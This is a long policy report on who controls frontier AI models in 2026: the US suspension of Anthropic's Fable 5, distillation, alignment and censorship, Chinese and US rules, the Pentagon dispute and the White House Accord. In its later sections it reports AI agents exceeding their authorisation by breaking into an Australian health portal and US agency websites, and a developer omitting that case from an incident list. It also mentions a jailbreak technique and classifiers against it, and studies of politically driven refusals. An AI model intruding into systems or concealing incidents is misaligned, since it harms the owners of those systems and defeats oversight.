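Anthropic thought the finding was minor. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published on the day of the order, the company said the technique had revealed a small number of simple, already known software flaws, which other public models could find without any such technique. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that in one case Fable 5 had also produced code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. The company reports that every model it tested could produce the same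 demonstration, including Claude Haiku 4.5, a much weaker Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI.

Anthropic ran these tests itself and had a commercial reason to play down the problem. Its account has some outside support from a security researcher who saw the underlying work and considered it ordinary defensive research, according to *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026). Hoefer also mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos and might copy it. Anthropic says the government never raised this. If this fear was the government's real motive, tests of the Amazon technique would do little to address it.

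Anthropic objected mainly to the standard for recalling a model. It argued that perfect resistance to such techniques is probably impossible at present, so recalling a model over one narrow flaw would stop every developer from releasing anything new if the standard were applied consistently. It didn't object to the government having the power to block unsafe releases, but it wanted that power to come from a statute with a transparent process based on technical facts.

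The disagreement is about how to decide when to control a model, and Hoefer distinguishes two approaches. Under the incremental-risk approach, the government asks whether the model lets an adversary do something that other available tools don't. Under the capability-based approach, a dangerous ability is enough to justify control, even if other models have it too. Anthropic was arguing from incremental risk. Hoefer thinks there is a serious argument for the capability-based approach, because a government can't take back an ability once it has spread, and officials who wait for proof that the ability is new may act too late. This approach is also easier to administer. But nearly every frontier model has some ability that an official could call sensitive, so the approach sets almost no limit on what the government may control.

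An earlier American rule, issued by the Biden administration in January 2025, had taken the incremental-risk approach. It required a licence to export the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI* explains that the rule exempted all published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, as measured by training compute. Every stronger open-weight release would therefore have freed some closed models from control. The Trump administration never enforced the rule. Because it covered exports of weights, it would have been little use in June, when Anthropic was selling foreigners access to its models without sending them the weights.

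### The terms of Fable 5's return

Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier to recognise the reported technique. The company says the classifier blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary programming. When the classifier blocks a request, the system notifies the user and sends the request to Claude Opus 4.8, an older model. Users as far away as Nigeria therefore regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July in a slightly different form, after a negotiation between one company and one government.

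Anthropic also made four commitments. It will give government partners early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, and assign staff to help with testing. It will quickly report significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse. It will set aside compute and create teams for joint research, and it will help develop a voluntary industry-wide standard. Some of this continues work the company had been doing with the government for nearly two years. Neither side has published a document making the commitments a condition of lifting the controls, though Lutnick's reference to protocols and releases suggests that the commitments mattered. He said the government had worked with the company to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*. "Approve" is a strong word, because the government was acting under an executive order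 that disclaims any licensing.

### OpenAI's staged release

OpenAI restricted access to a model without receiving any such letter. On 26 June it announced GPT-5.6, the generation that includes GPT-5.6 Sol, and at first limited it to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the government. The White House had asked for the limit because of the models' advanced capabilities. OpenAI called this a short-term step while it worked with the administration on a repeatable process for future releases, and it expected to widen access within weeks. Gold reports that OpenAI also said it didn't believe such a process "should become the long-term default".

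The request had no publicly known legal force. But OpenAI received it in the same month that its main rival lost its two best models in one evening, and the company probably took that into account. The Mondaq commentary similarly questions how voluntary a review under the executive order can be when export controls may follow. Anthropic received the letter even though it had cooperated with the government by previewing its models. However, it was also in litigation with the Pentagon at the time.

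Two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that by mid-July the Trump administration was choosing which companies could have the newest models (reprinted by ChinaTechNews as *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026). Before then, Anthropic and OpenAI made these choices themselves. A White House official denied that the administration approves releases by private companies. Both accounts could be accurate if officials suggest names and the companies accept them.

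### The rules in December 2026

As far as the public record shows, no general American rule in December 2026 requires a developer to get a licence before foreigners use a model on its servers. The June requirement no longer applies, and Holland & Knight note that the November chip rule removed the old control on model weights from the regulations. Foreign access is still limited by developers' own lists of supported countries, American sanctions, and any private agreement between a developer and the government about its newest model.

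The November rule affects access to models only indirectly, through the data centres that run them. The bureau based the rule on its control over the chips, and has not published a regulation adopting Lutnick's broader claim that access to a model is itself an export.

On 12 November three House committee chairmen asked for the Remote Access Security Act to be included in the annual defence bill, according to National Herald's *US tightens AI chip curbs to block China's remote access*. By early December congressional leaders had agreed to attach three bills, but the Act was not one of them. However, the June letter has not been repudiated, and the commerce secretary could send another at any time.

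### A shutdown is easier than a rule

The June case is strong evidence that a state can cut off a hosted model's users worldwide within hours. The US government only had to frighten one company that it had power over. It didn't need a new law or a court order, and it didn't have to find any of the users.

The shutdown was also broader than the order. Lutnick had not told Anthropic to cut off Americans, but the company did so because it couldn't tell them apart from foreigners. The disruption to Americans may have helped to shorten the shutdown. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect information on citizenship and nationality, according to the Mondaq commentary. In response to a future order, it could then cut off only foreigners, and fewer American customers would have reason to complain.

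The case is much weaker evidence that a government can make lasting rules this way. The controls lasted 18 days. Nothing about them appeared in the Federal Register, where the US government publishes its regulations, so other developers had no published text to follow. Even Anthropic could not tell from the letter how secure a model must be to stay on the market.

Hoefer makes the best case for the opposite view, arguing that individual enforcement decisions can accumulate until they work like a rule that nobody debated. Anthropic's commitments and OpenAI's staged release in the same month fit that description. But for now these arrangements look more like a habit than a rule, because they depend on the companies fearing another letter, and a new commerce secretary could drop them without telling anyone. A court could also rule that the department never had the power.

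The case is also a poor test of how much foreigners depend on American models, because they lost two models for less than three weeks and kept all the others. A longer cut-off would be a better test, but it would also drive customers away. At the G7 summit that month, President Macron of France warned that the ability to cut off access "from one day to the next" would harm the American AI companies as well as the economies that build on their models.

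### Open-weight models

A letter to Anthropic can't disable models that people in other countries have already downloaded. How much this matters depends on how good the downloadable models are. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation estimated in May 2026 that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July it judged GLM-5.2, from the Chinese developer Z.ai, comparable overall to an American model released about six months earlier. National Law Review reports both estimates and adds that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 topped a major coding leaderboard in July, ahead of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6. That result suggests the gap may be smaller in some kinds of work, though one leaderboard doesn't show that the models are equal.

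If the lag stays at six to eight months, a government that withholds an American model denies foreigners roughly that much progress. At that pace, an open-weight model would match Fable 5 between December 2026 and February 2027. A few months can matter a great deal in cybersecurity, where a defender wants to find flaws before an attacker does, but they matter much less for routine work such as sorting a tax office's letters.

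Withholding American models from foreign users also shrinks the lead that withholding depends on. Foreign customers compare open-weight models with the best American model they can get, which may not be the best one that exists. If American models reached them four months late, a six-month lead would shrink to two months for them.

Customers are already using the alternatives. In mid-2026, Chinese models handled about 61% of the text passing through OpenRouter, a service that lets customers switch between models, according to National Law Review. This probably overstates their share of the whole market, since large American customers tend to buy directly from a developer or a cloud company. Still, many customers choose a Chinese model when switching is easy. Open weights also give other countries a fallback if they lose access to American models.

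The fallback depends largely on decisions made in China. The leading Chinese developers were still publishing their weights in mid-2026, and China's government doesn't appear to have imposed anything like the June order on foreign users of Chinese models. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 in mid-June under a licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell it.

A Chinese developer or its government could still withhold the next release. Moonshot AI first offered Kimi K3 on 16 July and promised to publish its weights by 27 July, so for up to 11 days foreigners could use it only through services that could be turned off. The government could block the release of a model's weights during such a gap, or before the model is first offered. Foreign users would keep the models already released but gradually fall behind.

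### Distillation

Restricting access to a hosted model also makes it harder to copy through distillation. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model a large number of questions, discards the bad answers and trains its own model to produce answers like the remaining ones. The developer needs enough access to ask the questions, but doesn't need the stronger model's weights.

This can be very cheap compared with the original training. Suppose a company collects a million answers of 1,000 tokens each and uses them to train a 400-billion-parameter model it already has:

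Compute for distillation ≈ 6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × 10⁹
= 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP

That is one fifteen-thousandth of the compute in the earlier training example. The 750 chips that a Chinese company can rent without triggering the November rule would finish this step in a little over two hours, so chip controls do almost nothing to stop it. They do affect the earlier step, because the company must first have a capable model that can learn from the answers. A billion tokens can teach that model a style of reasoning or improve its programming, but won't supply everything the stronger model learned from trillions of tokens.

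The provider can try to stop the copying by closing suspicious accounts. A million questions from one customer would be easy to notice, but 1,000 accounts sending 1,000 questions each would look much more like ordinary customers, particularly if some bought access through a reseller. Limiting a model to 100 vetted organisations is far more effective, but it excludes almost all potential users.

How far this weakens the control point depends on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying the outputs of American models, which outsiders can't easily measure. Anthropic says such copying is one reason these developers have stayed close to the frontier. If it is right, keeping new American models from them would lengthen their lag, and access would be a stronger control point than the current gap suggests. If they rely mostly on their own research, the same restrictions would not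 slow them and would send them more customers.

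## Control over alignment methods

A model's answers depend partly on how its developer trained it. Outsiders can sometimes read the rules a developer starts from and can question the finished model, but they see little of the work in between.

### From a written rule to an answer about Crimea

A user might ask a chatbot who owns Crimea. Russia has controlled the peninsula since 2014, but most governments still regard it as part of Ukraine. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), a study of 118 million state media articles, points out that Russian media emphasise who holds the territory, while Ukrainian media emphasise its status in international law. After its initial training, a model has usually learned from both kinds of account and could give either answer. The developer then narrows the possible answers, typically in six steps.

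The first method is to write a model specification. OpenAI has published its Model Spec since 2024, and *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains how the company writes it. Any employee can propose a change, dozens have contributed text, and people from several departments approve the final version. OpenAI also takes public comments. Users and business customers can't override the hard rules, which mostly prohibit serious harm, but they can change the defaults. Objectivity is a default, which a customer can change only by asking explicitly. TechRadar's *OpenAI just updated its 187-page rulebook* mentions a section headed "Assume an objective point of view". This instruction doesn't settle the Crimea question, since an answer based on who controls Crimea and an answer based on law could both be called objective.

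Outsiders can read OpenAI's Model Spec, but a critic in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a post on the forum LessWrong, complains that this is worth little unless OpenAI commits to keep publishing it in full. The critic also worries that a more powerful model used only inside the company could follow a different spec.

Developers also control alignment through example answers. The Model Spec contains a few, usually pairing a good answer with a bad one. In one example, a user wants a business plan for a tobacco company. The good answer supplies the plan, while the bad one first asks the user to justify the company ethically. For training, a developer can have staff or contractors write many more answers for the model to imitate. In an answer about Crimea, a writer might put either the legal position or Russian control first. Writers choose the order by following the developer's instructions,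 which outsiders rarely see.

Nobody can write an example for every question, so developers also collect judgements of the model's answers. For example, the model produces two answers to a question about Crimea, and a human rater or another AI model picks the better one. Ball and Hackemann (2026), in *Position*, point out that the developer selects the raters, briefs them and decides which judgements to use.

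The developer then trains a second model, called a reward model, to give each answer a score that predicts the raters' choices:

Probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If 80% of raters prefer the answer that puts the legal position first, its score has to be higher by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39. The developer adjusts the original model towards higher-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In an idealised case with only two possible answers, which the model at first gives equally often, the result is:

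Odds of A over B after training = e^((score of A − score of B) / β)

Here β is the strength of the penalty. If β is 1, the model puts the legal position first 80% of the time, the same share as the raters who prefer it. If β is 0.5, the odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%, which leaves the minority's preferred position first only 6% of the time. If β stays at 0.5 but only 30% of raters prefer the legal position, the model puts it first about 16% of the time. The developer chooses both the raters and the penalty, and outsiders can rarely find out what it chose.

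The fifth step adds system prompts and filters without changing the model's weights. A system prompt is a set of instructions, usually hidden from the user, that comes before every conversation. Filters, such as the classifiers on Fable 5, block certain questions or answers. Ball and Hackemann cite *Financial Times* journalists who saw Yi-large, a Chinese model, write an answer critical of Xi Jinping and then replace it with a refusal. OpenAI promises never to use system messages to compromise objectivity in its own products, such as ChatGPT. Its business customers can add their own instructions, so a newspaper in Kyiv could have its chatbot follow Ukrainian legal usage.

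If the chatbot searches the web, its answer also depends on what it finds. AI systems cite Russian state media about five times as often in response to questions in Russian as to questions in English, according to *Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (2026).

Finally, the developer tests the model before release. OpenAI has published a set of test scenarios that covers as much of the Model Spec as possible, along with its models' results. But the company decides which failures are serious enough to delay a release.

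Once a model is released, anyone can ask it about Crimea. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (Alali, Maasfeh and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on the question, using three wordings for each. Answers from eight models, including DeepSeek, supported Ukraine, while those from Mistral-7B, a small French model, supported Russia. Mistral-7B's developer had no obvious reason to want that result, so it looks more like an accident of training than a policy. At least some of the prompts listed the two countries as the only options, which left little room for an answer that explains both positions.

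Across the disputes in the study, models' answers tended to favour the side whose language the user wrote in. A Russian and a Ukrainian writing in their own languages may therefore get different answers from the same model, even if nobody at the developer intended it.

### When AI systems judge the answers

Human judgement is slow. At 30 comparisons an hour, a million comparisons would take one person about 20 years of full-time work.

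Scalable alignment methods give much of the judging to AI. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a list of written principles. The developer then trains the model on AI preferences based on those principles instead of on human ratings. In OpenAI's deliberative alignment, the model learns to reason through written policies before it answers.

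Suppose the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier training example does the judging, and each comparison takes 1,500 tokens:

Compute for judging ≈ 2 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10⁹)
= 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

At the speed assumed earlier, 750 chips could finish this in a little over an hour. A developer could rewrite its principle on disputed borders and have a million new judgements within hours, though it would still have to retrain and test the model.

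When an AI judge replaces human raters, the few people who write its principles gain a great deal of influence. The judge applies their text to every comparison, and every copy of the finished model inherits the result. Replacing human raters also removes a check on the developer, because they can misread an instruction, refuse to follow it or tell a journalist about it. However, the principles don't fully determine the judge's decisions, since its reading of a word like "objective" also depends on its earlier training.

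Controlling an alignment method is also different from choosing a model's values. Anthropic researchers published Constitutional AI in 2022, so another developer can use the procedure with different principles. According to Ball and Hackemann, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, revealed plans in May 2024 for a chatbot that follows political guidelines, including Xi Jinping's 14-point political philosophy. A government can choose a model's values without understanding the method if it has power over a company that does.

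### The censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann argue that by improving alignment methods, researchers are unintentionally building "a censor's toolkit". A technique that stops a model from explaining how to make a bomb can also stop it from describing a massacre, because the technique works the same way for good and bad purposes. They accept that people will disagree about many cases, such as hate speech. But even on a strict definition, they say, a developer or government misuses alignment if it uses it to violate internationally recognised human rights, or to serve a few powerful people at the expense of users who can't see the decision.

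They map three groups of techniques by what a censor would need to use them:

| | Filtering the initial training data | Training on preferences or guidelines | System prompts and filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access needed | The initial training process | The weights | The running service |
| Compute | Very high | Moderate to high | Negligible to moderate |
| Expertise | High | Moderate to high | Low to moderate |
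| Ease of change | Moderate to difficult | Moderate | Easy |
| Depth of effect | Fundamental | Persistent | Superficial |

Their evidence comes largely from news reports. Chinese companies filter "problematic" material out of their training data, and the Communist Party's newspaper, the *People's Daily*, has built a "mainstream values corpus" for training local models. In the United States, Elon Musk publicly promised to fix answers from his company's model, Grok, that he disagreed with. Grok's tone soon changed, apparently because of a new system prompt, and it began to promote claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. These cases are good evidence that states and owners already use alignment methods in this way, but much weaker evidence of how common it is, particularly among developers whose owners don't announce their intentions.

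Ball and Hackemann want developers to disclose their alignment policies and data, at least to independent auditors. They also want tests that can detect suppressed information without the developer's cooperation, enough competition to give users a choice of models, and better public education. They ask researchers to discuss deliberate misuse in their papers instead of inserting a standard sentence about ethics. They consider alignment research necessary to prevent serious harm and don't want to stop it.

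Disclosure and competition would help least in countries where the state censors models, although the need is greatest there. As Ball and Hackemann acknowledge, a disclosure law doesn't solve the problem of state censorship, and American models are not available in China. Independent tests look more promising, because researchers abroad can run them on any model they can use.

Alignment methods would let a government keep a useful model and remove only the answers it dislikes. A government could censor without them by banning the model, but a ban is obvious, and the country loses everything else the model can do. Libertarians might object that ways of getting past a model's safeguards are insurance against censorship, like the private networks people use to evade internet censorship. On this view, stronger safeguards would stop some criminals but would also make censorship harder to escape.

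### How models from different countries answer

*Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) tested four Chinese and five American models on 145 questions about Chinese politics, repeating the set in 100 separate conversations. The topics came from posts that China had censored, Human Rights Watch reports and blocked Wikipedia pages. When asked in Chinese, Baichuan refused 60% of the questions, DeepSeek about 36%, Ernie Bot 32% and ChatGLM 10%. No American model refused more than 2.8%. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6–10% for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned winner of the Nobel Peace Prize, as a Japanese scientist.

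Chinese training data could explain some of this, since decades of censorship have removed many subjects from the Chinese internet. But Pan and Xu found that the choice between Chinese and English mattered much less than whether the model was Chinese or American. The gap also narrowed on 30 less sensitive topics, so Chinese models don't simply refuse more of everything. ChatGLM, which refused least among the Chinese models, came out before China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. This is consistent with regulation causing the refusals, but it is only one model, and its academic origins could also explain why it refused less. The models date from 2023 and early 2025, so the percentages may be out of date.

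Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears*, tested newer models with a cleverer design. They wrote 216 requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity, in matching sets that differed only in the place names and the word for the government. The models refused these shares of the English requests:

| | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in an invented place |
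|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed advice on organising a petition in a Canadian city but directed the user to official channels when the city was Chinese. Only the city differed between the requests, so general caution can't explain the difference.

The Chinese models refused 60% of requests to help organise people and 33% of requests that only expressed an opinion. They were more likely to refuse to help with organising even when it supported the government. This resembles earlier findings on Chinese social media, where censors mainly targeted posts that could bring people together. But the models also refused 42% of requests that only criticised the government. Three of the four correctly labelled such criticism as non-mobilising 95% of the time, so mislabelling doesn't explain their refusals.

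The American models also refused more often when a request concerned China, although Chinese law doesn't govern them. Liu and colleagues can't tell whether data, training or regulation produced the pattern in either group. They estimated that the gap between Chinese and American models was 18 percentage points larger for political requests than for other harmful ones, but with only eight models, this difference could easily have been due to chance.

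When Liu and colleagues repeated the experiment in Chinese, 23% of the Chinese models' answers deflected the request without openly refusing it, compared with 2% in English. A regulator who counts only refusals would miss these deflections.

A model's political leanings depend on more than its country of origin. In *Large language models reflect the ideology of their creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2026) had 19 models describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages in late 2024. Each model then rated how favourable its own descriptions were. The ratings differed among models from Arab countries, China, Russia and the West, but they also differed among American models, especially on progressive values. Teuken, a German model whose developers wanted it to reflect European values, stood out from the rest in French and Spanish, which suggests that a developer's intentions can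 have an effect that outsiders can measure.

Most users will rarely notice these differences. *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025) tested models on a range of social issues between July and September 2025 and found that DeepSeek refused 2.5% of requests in English and 2.7% in Chinese, compared with 3.9% for GPT-4.1 and 1.2% for GPT-5. The models differed mainly in which topics they refused. Similarly, in the study by Alali and colleagues, DeepSeek gave the same answer as most of the other models about Crimea but was the only one to support China's position in the South China Sea. Trained behaviour therefore works as a national rule on a fairly small set of subjects, some of which matter a great deal to the government concerned.

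### Chinese rules on model content

China adopted its Interim Measures for generative AI in 2023. Article 4 requires AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and bars them from producing content that incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity. Article 17 requires any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm before release. Pan and Xu report that 238 services completed this process in 2024. Companies that break the rules face penalties under China's cybersecurity and data laws (Article 21).

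The Chinese government also regulates the training data and labelling that shape a model's behaviour. *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translates the national safety standard that took effect on 1 November 2025. Under one of the standard's tests, as summarised by Tech Jacks Solutions, which sells compliance services, a developer must clean a dataset before registering the service if more than 5% of the data is illegal or contrary to core socialist values. A companion standard, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *Cybersecurity technology* (2025), covers the people who label training data, including their safety training and checks on their work.

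The CAC reportedly also makes developers prepare 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and 5,000 to 10,000 prompts that the model must refuse. About half of these prompts concern political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party, according to Ball and Hackemann. The regulator can therefore shape a model without writing its code.

Enforcement is uneven. During a campaign from April to July 2025, the CAC had companies strengthen their filters for politically sensitive material, and it reported that Baichuan had stopped using questionable data. But CSET doubts that the government can enforce the strictest parts of the safety standard while Chinese companies compete fiercely and release new models quickly.

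### The American procurement rule

The US government uses its power as a customer to influence how models are aligned. The July 2025 executive order on "woke AI" sets two principles for the language models that federal agencies buy. "Truth-seeking" requires a model to be accurate and to acknowledge uncertainty. "Ideological neutrality" prohibits developers from deliberately building partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user asks for these judgements or can readily see them.

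The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) turns those principles into contract terms. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. They must obtain the developer's acceptable-use policy and a summary of the model, and give users a way to report biased answers. They may also ask about training that affects factual accuracy, about system prompts and filters, and about changes made to comply with another government's rules. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can end the contract. The Department of Energy (2026) was applying these terms to its own purchases by May. The terms expire in December 2027 unless the budget office extends them.

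The budget office's rules are much weaker than the Chinese system. They set no list of questions and no pass mark, exempt national security systems, and advise agencies not to demand model weights where possible. A company that dislikes the terms can give up federal sales and keep its other customers. But training separate models is expensive, so a developer that wants federal contracts might change the model everyone uses. Ball and Hackemann make the same argument about companies that want access to the Chinese market.

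The two principles can also conflict. An official who cares most about truth-seeking might want an answer about Crimea to state the territory's legal status plainly, while one who cares most about neutrality might object that this seems to take a side. A vendor has to guess which official will review its model. Ball and Hackemann think the US Constitution would probably stop the government from ordering developers to censor their models, but may protect an owner who chooses to.

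### How far control of the methods goes

Researchers have published the main alignment methods, so no government or company can keep the basic procedures from a competent rival. Compute isn't a great obstacle either, since the million AI judgements in the earlier example would take about one thirty-thousandth of the compute used to train the model. But the rival also needs a capable model to apply the methods to. In this respect, control over alignment comes mostly from control over weights, which the developer of an open-weight model gives up.

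However, most people who download a model won't retrain it. If the developer has trained political restrictions into the weights, they will remain in products built on the model in other countries, whereas restrictions in the developer's own filters won't. Liu and colleagues couldn't distinguish between the two kinds of restriction, though they found a smaller gap between requests about China and other requests in the two small open-weight models they tested.

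Training data may matter more than the training method for some languages. State media make up as much as 17.8% of the web data available for training models in Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*. A government that publishes enough text can therefore influence foreign models without contacting their developers. Ball and Hackemann argue that this is why some Western models censor themselves in Simplified Chinese. Pan and Xu's comparison suggests that, for widely used languages, a developer's choices have a larger effect than the language of the data.

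Skilled staff are probably another advantage. OpenAI describes putting the Model Spec into practice as "both an art and an active area of research", which implies that reading the published papers isn't enough. The studies above can't measure how much staff skill matters, because they compare only finished models.

### When training fails

Even OpenAI's skilled staff can't reliably make a model follow the company's Model Spec. According to OpenAI, training can lag behind changes to the text, teach something by accident or miss unusual situations. A model can also give the right answers in training for the wrong reasons, then behave differently in a new situation. OpenAI calls deliberative alignment helpful but not a complete solution.

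An instruction to a model can have more effect than its developer presumably wanted. Ball and Hackemann report that after Grok's developer told it to be more "politically incorrect", it produced antisemitic answers and praised Hitler. In 2026, American developers also disclosed cases of models going beyond what their developers had authorised during long tasks. These failures are more worrying than a biased answer, because a model that can use other computer systems can do damage before anyone reads its output.

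How much this weakens the control point depends on what the developer is trying to control. A censor can tolerate many failures, because most users will give up if a chatbot refuses most questions about protests. But a rule against breaking into other people's computers has to work almost every time, and current methods can't guarantee that. Developers therefore have more control over what a model says about Crimea than over what it does during a long task. If a developer loses control of a model's actions, that control doesn't necessarily pass to a government or rival.

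## Whether governments or companies hold the control

Developers hold the weights of frontier models and write their specifications, but they must obey the laws of the country they work in. In 2026 the US government and American developers clashed several times over who decides what a model may do. Each side could usually block the other but could not easily compel it to act.

### What each side can make the other do

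A government can require a licence, as the US Commerce Department did when it forced Anthropic to suspend two models in June 2026. It can attach conditions to what it buys, as the US government does with its rules on "woke AI". It can blacklist a company, which also affects that company's other customers. It can also compel a company to hand over evidence. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, is investigating several AI developers and, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026), will probably force executives to testify and produce documents.

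Officials who want a model to behave differently still need its developer to retrain it, and the developer can refuse. A developer can also hold back a model or slow its own research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety work could keep up. Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer xAI, replied that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public. If they did, only the companies would have the most capable models, and officials would depend on them to learn what the models could do.

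Companies don't always tell governments promptly about incidents involving their AI. Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, recounts that an OpenAI agent broke into the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health system, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August but didn't inform the Australian government until 10 September, when it wrote to a public mailbox. Days later, it published a list of incidents that omitted the case.

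OpenAI also failed to notice that its agents had got into websites of the US Commerce Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American capital markets. Transluce, an independent lab, found the intrusions. The Commerce Department, which forced Anthropic to withdraw two models over security, apparently didn't know about the intrusion into its own website either.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

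Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, and the two sides later fell out over how the military could use Claude. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use it for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Under the Pentagon's terms, the law would be the only limit on use, and government lawyers would usually be the first to interpret it.

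After the talks failed, President Trump and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, accused Anthropic in February 2026 of endangering national security. On 3 March Hegseth formally barred the company's products from the Pentagon's supply chain, as the law firm Steptoe describes in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). He relied on 10 U.S.C. § 3252, a section of the code that governs the military, and the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA).

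Besides ending a contract, this means that a company that builds software for the Pentagon may now have to find out where it uses Claude in that work, report it, and stop if the Pentagon tells it to. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) warns that the restriction might even apply to a contractor's administrative work, depending on the case.

Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts and got opposite results. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, ruled that the designation under 10 U.S.C. § 3252 was unlawful retaliation. Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*, reports that Lin also found no meaningful threat to national security from the company's products. She concluded that officials wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising the government,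 and had no real basis for believing it would sabotage its model.

On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the FASCSA designation by two votes to one. The case depended largely on the word "manipulate" in the statute, which covers the risk that someone "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product. Anthropic argued that "manipulate" implies malice, like the words before it. The majority disagreed, and Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the test depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

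The government had shown that Claude refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had objected to a potential operation as a breach of its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people could die if the model refused to cooperate during a military operation. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, which criticizes the ruling, points out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals. The government also dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government's version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

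Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that the law does not treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk (quoted in ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026).

The Pentagon's worry about reliability is reasonable even if Anthropic acted in good faith. But the majority's reasoning could apply to any developer, because all developers train their models to refuse some requests and can update those models. The reasoning also supports the idea that trained behaviour can function as a rule, since two judges accepted that a company's training choices could limit what the US military does with a model.

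On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Such requests usually fail, but Morse thinks this one will probably succeed, because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

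No decision on the request was public by early December 2026. For now, the Pentagon can keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in Pentagon work. Lin's ruling still stands, and the appeals court's decision doesn't stop other federal agencies from using Claude.

The government has therefore excluded Anthropic from military work without getting the terms it wanted. It may have more success with other companies that watched the dispute. *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban* (Varona, 2026) reports Anthropic's argument that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands. If a developer quietly dropped a restriction to avoid such punishment, there would be no court record, so outsiders can't tell how often this happens.

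### The White House Accord

Four days after the appeals court's ruling, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes a single page on which each company makes four commitments:

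1. It will monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical threats, and prevent them from hacking other systems.
2. It will give an internal team the job of checking that these controls work and fixing any problems.
3. It will work with an independent external auditor or evaluator, who will assess the same controls.
4. It will have an independent committee of its board receive reports from the internal teams and external auditors, and make sure the company fixes what they find.

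The companies also agreed to meet to develop common standards. They accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", according to the text reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

The accord has no legal force of its own, although Trump called it "morally binding". Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither creates a government-appointed auditor nor sets a common way to test models. Görgen objects that no public authority receives the reports. A company could therefore hire a lenient auditor, have it report to the company's own directors, and publish nothing.

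Enforcement might still be possible indirectly. The FTC can treat a broken public promise as a deceptive practice, so a company that signed the accord and ignored it could face a case. The agency would first need evidence of this, and the company would hold most of it.

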